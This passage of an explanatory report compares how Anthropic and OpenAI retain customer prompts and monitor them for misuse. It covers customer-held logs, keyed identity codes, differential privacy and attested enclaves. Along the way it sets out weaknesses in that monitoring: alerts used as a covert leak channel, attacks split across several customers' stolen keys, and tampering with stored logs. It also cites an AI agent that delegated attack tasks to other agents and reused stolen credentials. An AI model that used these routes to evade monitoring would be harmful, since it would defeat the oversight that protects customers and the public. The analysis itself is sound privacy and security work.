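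On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for prompts and replies on its most capable models, which it calls covered models. Business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on to use these models, but could keep ZDR for older ones. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats the company already stored. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models as of November, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

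Software scans the stored conversations, a small group of approved employees can open some of them, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic later loosened its description of these limits. Under its June policy, employees could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing, and their tools prevented copying and export. The later version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, lists a flag for "potential harm" as one example of a reason for access and no longer mentions the block on copying.

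The exception to deletion also broadened. In June, Anthropic could keep text beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. Under the later wording, a flag from the automated system is enough. That could matter a lot, because even an accurate detector can wrongly flag thousands of accounts. *Covered Models* still refers to safety investigations, so customers can't easily tell which rule applies.

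Many customers, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic they had difficulty using models with data retention. A company that adds a supplier with access to sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and update their contracts. Some companies must also follow rules that limit who may see privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't give Anthropic reviewers access. Larkfield would have similar trouble with the two patients' names.

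OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it directly with Anthropic's rule. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) keep their prompts and replies in storage they control, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The system is for eligible business and API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR, are unchanged.

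About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also lets customers store the text themselves. CX Today attributed the change to customer pressure and noted that it followed OpenAI's offer. But work on the design probably began earlier. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months working with Anthropic on who would hold the data and keys and when a person could look at the data. The group's members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Bank of America.

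In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use ZDR with the Fable models for their own internal business applications. If Larkfield qualified, Dana's check of the login page would probably count as internal use, but the appointment assistant that Larkfield sells to clinics might need separate terms. Anthropic can withdraw this option, including in response to misuse. The 30-day rule remains the default, and the temporary offer doesn't include the Mythos models. CX Today therefore overstated the change when it reported in a headline that Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1.

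Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had reached public beta by November 24. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that EFS works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud host runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves the host's environment.

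OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper. Its documentation now cites the white paper and describes the system as a form of ZDR with its own set-up guide. On November 25, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of another feature, private inference, with a small group of customers. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, the feature is in alpha and has no published price.

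Private inference protects text while the model is working on it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes a system that keeps prompts and replies encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, so OpenAI can't read them. Zero data retention (ZDR) alone doesn't offer this protection, and in the Dragos tests thieves copied live requests flagged for ZDR.

### Who holds the text, the keys and the flags

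*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that customers ask where a company stores their data, how long it keeps them and what it does with them. With safety monitoring, customers also need to know who receives a flag and who can read the text that triggered it. EFS offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. The table assumes that the customer has chosen all three.

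| | Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic, EFS | OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Anthropic, or the cloud host for Bedrock and Google | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI | OpenAI, for flagged text |
| Who holds the keys | Customer-managed keys are optional | Customer | Customer | Not specified | Not specified |
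| What the provider's staff can learn | The text of flagged conversations | No text | Category and severity of an alert | No text, unless the law requires human review | Flagged text |
| Who receives a flag | Anthropic | Customer | Customer in full, OpenAI in brief | OpenAI; probably the customer too | OpenAI |
| Who reviews the text | Approved Anthropic staff | Customer's staff | Customer's staff | Software only, with the same legal exception | OpenAI staff |
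| Main exceptions | Longer storage after a flag or for legal reasons | None listed in the announcement | Suspected child abuse images; OpenAI can withdraw ZDR | Suspected child abuse images | Text that isn't flagged keeps its usual treatment |

OpenAI's Private Retention and Safety Retention can override a zero data retention (ZDR) setting. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after notifying them in writing. Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", it stores the customer's text in encrypted logs that only software reads, unless the law requires human review. Under Safety Retention, it may store text that its classifiers flag, and its employees may read that text.

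OpenAI limits Safety Retention to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but sets no comparable condition for Private Retention. OpenAI could therefore write to a hospital that has built a service on one model to say that it is moving the hospital's text onto its own servers. The hospital would have to accept that or change models. This seriously qualifies what OpenAI called a "clear promise" in August.

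In August, OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own servers for which only customers would hold the keys. In its description of Private Retention, OpenAI mentions encryption but doesn't say who holds the keys. OpenAI may be able to decrypt the text, because the policy makes an exception for legally required human review, and without a key OpenAI would need the customer's help to carry one out.

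Most of these protections are still promises. The September announcement includes endorsements from customers who helped design EFS, but neither it nor OpenAI's August preview mentions an independent audit. A bank can check that its logs are in its own account and see when somebody uses its key. These checks don't show what the provider's software does with the text after reading it, or whether a copy remains.

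Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, makes a similar point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible, since security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but thinks the difficulty is verification. He also observes that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Customers therefore need to know what the system retains, and several techniques can reduce how much it does.

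### Replacing identities with keyed codes

A detector can link requests from the same account without using the account holder's identity. The provider can replace each account ID, card number and network address with a code before passing the data to the detector.

A standard function combines a secret key with Larkfield's account ID to produce a code such as "a91f", which is hard to reverse without the key. The same ID always produces the same code, so the detector can link the 30 suspicious requests that a91f sent over two weeks. If 40 accounts pay with one card, all 40 records contain the same card code. To identify a91f, someone with access to the key has to calculate the codes of known accounts until one matches. The provider can give the key to a separate team and require a second person's approval to use it.

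A code made without a secret key protects much less. The older but still common address format, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and a fast graphics card can calculate the unkeyed code for every one in seconds. Anyone who steals the log could then look up the original addresses.

Keyed codes also remove information that investigators sometimes want. Two neighbouring network addresses produce different codes, so a detector can't tell that 200 accounts connect from one small block of addresses unless the provider also makes a code for the block. If the provider changes its key every month to limit tracking, it can't link a request in January with one in March.

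The codes don't hide anything in the prompt itself. Dana's source code may contain Larkfield's name, and the server log contains the patients' names. The technique works best for billing and security records, where identities are in known fields.

### Keeping scores longer than text

As in the earlier example of a patient attacker, a provider can delete the text of prompts quickly and keep risk scores for longer. Suppose 10 million accounts each send ten prompts a day. If the provider keeps all text for 30 days, it holds the text of 3 billion prompts at any time. If it instead keeps everyone's text for seven days, scores for 90 days, and the text of 10,000 flagged accounts for 60 days, it holds the text of about 705 million prompts, so a thief or a lawyer with a court order would find about three-quarters less text.

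The provider pays for this in evidence, because a reviewer may find that most of the prompts behind a warning are gone.

A provider also can't use a better classifier to update the scores of prompts it has deleted. If Anthropic or OpenAI discovers a new kind of attack in March and retrains its classifier, it can't rescan deleted prompts from January. A prompt that the old classifier scored at 0.1 keeps that score, even if the new one would have scored it at 0.9. The provider can reduce this problem by keeping more detail than a single score, but more detailed records reveal more about the prompts.

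Some derived records are almost as sensitive as the text. A detector can compare prompts by turning each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software could reconstruct 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. A provider that deletes Dana's prompt after seven days but keeps its embedding for a year therefore still has much of the prompt's content. A capability list with 64 yes-or-no entries is much safer because it can't record a patient's name.

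### How an attested enclave works

An attested enclave is isolated hardware that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. It could let the provider's software scan a customer's logs without giving the provider's employees access. For Larkfield, a scan might work like this:

1. The provider shows the scanning program to Larkfield or an auditor and calculates its fingerprint, a number that changes if anybody alters the program.
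2. A server's processor loads the program into memory that it isolates and encrypts, so the people who run the server can't read what is inside.
3. The processor measures the loaded program and signs the resulting fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip.
4. Larkfield's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If both are correct, it sends the enclave the key to the logs.
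5. The program decrypts the logs, scans them, sends out an alert category and severity, and erases the text.

The signature shows which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint. Reading the code won't fully explain how a classifier behaves, because that depends on millions or billions of learned numbers that no auditor can read like ordinary instructions.

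The program's output also needs limits. An alert with 16 possible categories and four severities can take one of 64 values, so it can carry 6 bits of information. These bits are meant to describe a risk, but a malicious program could use them to leak a password through a series of false alerts, at roughly one character per alert. A strict cap on the number of alerts would make it impractical to leak long documents this way, but not a short password.

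Enclaves have also had security flaws. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using a device that cost less than $1,000 and connected to the server's memory. The attack requires physical access, which most criminals lack but the company running the servers has. Enclaves are supposed to protect customers from that company. Intruders can also bypass the hardware protections, as in NEAR AI's breach, which exposed live requests in a confidential mode.

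OpenAI's November test uses this kind of hardware to run the model. The company didn't say in its August preview whether the software for Private Safety Processing also runs in enclaves, and Anthropic didn't mention enclaves when it announced EFS. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, presents attestation and encryption as a basis for safety checks that don't make routine human access the default. Tetali calls the subject "an open area of exploration".

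### Trend reports and differential privacy

Regulators and researchers often want totals rather than users' names. They might ask whether requests for help with malware are rising, or whether a new safeguard has reduced them. A provider can answer these questions from its logs without showing anyone a conversation.

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Clio extracts general patterns, leaves out groups below a minimum size, and automatically checks for information about individuals. Anthropic says it has tested and audited the results extensively.

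Minimum group sizes help, but someone can sometimes get around them by comparing two reports. If one report shows that 50 Larkfield employees asked about depression, and a report produced the day after Dana left shows 49, a reader can guess that Dana was one of the 50, even though both groups may be well above the minimum.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding calculated random noise to each result. For any two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, it requires:

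probability of a result with Dana's data ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without them

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection but requires more noise. With ε = 1, including or leaving out Dana's data can make any result at most e, or about 2.72, times as likely.

For a simple count, a common method at ε = 1 adds noise that changes the total by 3 or less about 95% of the time. If 4,210 accounts triggered the malware filter in October and 6,105 did in November, a regulator might see 4,209 and 6,107. The noise hides whether Dana was among them and barely affects the trend.

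The same guarantee prevents the result from identifying an abuser. Suppose an investigator believes there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that Dana is one. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence, Bayes' theorem, gives:

new odds ≤ e^ε × old odds

The old odds are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying them by 2.72 gives a new probability of about 2.7 in 100,000. No result with ε = 1 can raise the investigator's suspicion of Dana above that level. This assumes that other people's records don't depend on whether Dana is an abuser.

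Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10 million accounts and 100 abusers, the provider knows exactly who the abusers are and wants to publish a yes-or-no flag for every account at ε = 1. The most accurate flag it can publish is correct 73% of the time. It would flag 73 abusers and about 2.7 million innocent accounts, so even with perfect detection, only 2.7 in 100,000 flagged accounts would belong to abusers.

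A larger ε would make flags more accurate but weaken the protection. Repeated reports also weaken it, because their ε values add up. Ten reports about the same people at ε = 1 give a total of 10, which could raise suspicion from 1 in 100,000 to about 18%. A provider that publishes every week therefore needs a limit on the total. It also has to apply the guarantee to each person rather than each account, or someone with 40 accounts would get much weaker protection than someone with one.

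Noise like this suits the trend reports that Strauss and colleagues proposed, but to stop an abuser, a provider has to learn something about a particular account.

### A customer who is the abuser

EFS sends its flags to the customer. If a thief has stolen Larkfield's API key, or one of its AI agents has started breaking into databases, Larkfield is the victim and will want to know. If Larkfield is a front for criminals, they learn from the flag that they have been detected.

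Pogorelec illustrates the need for monitoring across requests with an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and reused stolen credentials between sessions. Software with access to several sessions might well recognise this pattern. But if the attackers had opened the account themselves, EFS would send them the warning.

Anthropic also offers EFS only to eligible organisations, which should exclude most fraudulent accounts like those in the distillation campaigns. Its classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and it has said that its usage policy and enforcement systems apply to all traffic from customers with temporary ZDR. However, it didn't say in the September announcement whether it also receives EFS flags or what it would do if a customer ignored a serious one.

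OpenAI is better placed here because it receives its own signal and can use it to decide whether to suspend an account, but it has to decide from only a category and a severity. If it wants to read the text, it can impose Safety Retention, but it must notify the customer in advance, and a criminal who gets the notice will probably stop or move to another provider.

A dishonest customer might also tamper with logs in its own storage. The provider could detect this without keeping any text by storing a fingerprint of each entry when the request passes through its servers. If the customer later deleted or altered an entry, its fingerprint would have no match in the logs. Neither company mentioned such a check when it announced its system.

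### An attack through several customers

Suppose a thief steals API keys from five companies and uses each for one step of an attack. Each company's storage contains one harmless-looking request, encrypted with that company's own encryption key. A program that scans only Larkfield's logs cannot read the other four requests.

EFS can compare accounts that belong to the same customer. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether EFS also compares text from different customers, and the banks that helped design the system might not want that.

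The provider can still compare the metadata that ZDR leaves behind, but a careful thief would use a different network address for each key.

Keyed codes and capability lists could help with the rest. The software in each customer's storage could send the provider a short list of what each request made possible, with a code for the connection in place of an identity. The provider would use the same secret key for all customers, so that matching connections produced matching codes. The provider would then learn a little about every customer's work, including that of innocent customers, and would see when two companies shared a user. A single enclave with access to all five customers' logs would reveal less to the provider's staff and could compare the full text. However, all five companies would have to give their keys to the same program, which would make it a very attractive target.

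### A wrong flag that the provider can't check

Dana's prompt about the login page could easily trigger an alert for cyber misuse. Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer could read the prompt and see that the code belonged to Larkfield. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would see a category and a severity, and Larkfield would have to explain the alert.

OpenAI lets customers investigate with their own records and choose whether to share text in an appeal. Larkfield could send Dana's prompt with the patients' names removed, but OpenAI would have to trust that Larkfield had sent the real prompt and hadn't left out a worse one. OpenAI could check this against a fingerprint of the original only if Larkfield sent the prompt unaltered, names included, or if the system kept a separate fingerprint for each part. Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved challenges of such designs.

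Under EFS, Larkfield makes the first decision, and its staff know what Dana was working on. The alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, contains neither prompts nor replies, so someone has to find the conversation in Larkfield's logs. A large bank has trained staff for this, but Larkfield is small, so the alert would probably go to Dana, its security engineer.

Letting a corporate customer control its own logs protects the company's secrets, but it can leave employees with less privacy from their employer. Employees may have more to fear from a colleague reading their logs than from a stranger at Anthropic doing so. Someone who asked the model about a pregnancy or a dispute with a manager, for example, might prefer that nobody at work opened the log. The customer could reduce this risk by letting only a few reviewers open flagged text and recording each time they do.

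Providers also lose a way to improve their detectors. If Anthropic's staff don't review flags and the company doesn't use the text to train its classifiers, it won't know how many flags were wrong unless customers tell it. Customers could mark each flag as right or wrong without sending any text. This would produce useful error rates if the customers were honest, but an abuser would presumably mark every flag as wrong.

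Gogia thinks ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer. In August he said the companies disagreed about evidence, because Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. EFS has since moved Anthropic's text to the customer as well. The remaining difference is that OpenAI keeps a short alert it can act on.

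### A change to the scanning program

Detectors need frequent updates because attackers change their methods, but each update also lets the provider search for something new. An update could make a detector that Larkfield approved for finding cyberattacks flag customers who are building a competing product, even while the prompts stayed in Larkfield's own storage.

An enclave would reveal that the program had changed, because the program's fingerprint would be different. If Larkfield has configured the key service to accept anything the provider signs, the update goes through automatically, and the fingerprint protects Larkfield from intruders but not from the provider. If Larkfield must approve every version, a new detector might wait weeks for an approval meeting, and a dishonest customer could refuse it.

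A public log of approved classifier versions would be a reasonable compromise. Apple does something like this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices, by publishing the software for outsiders to inspect. An AI provider could publish each version's fingerprint, let independent auditors examine the classifier confidentially, and release urgent updates immediately if an audit followed within days. Publishing the classifier itself would be riskier, since attackers could test their prompts against it until one got through.

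Anthropic says EFS looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. The word "including" means this list may not be complete. Customers would be better protected if their contracts contained a complete list and required notice before the provider added to it.

### A court order

Under EFS, Anthropic would have no stored copy of Larkfield's conversations if a court ordered it to hand them over. The other side would have to ask Larkfield, which would at least know about the request and could object to it, for example as too broad. The *New York Times* case gives some support for this protection, since the May 2025 preservation order didn't cover API customers with ZDR.

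The protection is weaker if the provider stores the text, even in encrypted form. Under Private Retention, OpenAI would hold logs that a court could order it to preserve. Whether it could also produce them in readable form would depend on who had the keys. Customers considering this arrangement should ask OpenAI who would have them, because logs can be encrypted whether or not OpenAI can read them.

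A court might also order a provider to change its software so that it copies future requests. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought it, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled how far such orders can go. An AI provider whose software already reads every prompt would struggle to argue that copying some of them was technically impossible. If the software ran in an enclave, the new version would have a new fingerprint, so Larkfield's key service could refuse to send it the key.

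A court could still obtain alerts and metadata. A record that Larkfield triggered a severe cyber alert at 23:42 on November 3 contains none of Dana's words, but it could be damaging in a lawsuit or a newspaper. OpenAI's arrangement creates such a record at OpenAI. A provider can limit the damage by deleting alerts soon after someone resolves them and by noting which ones were wrong.
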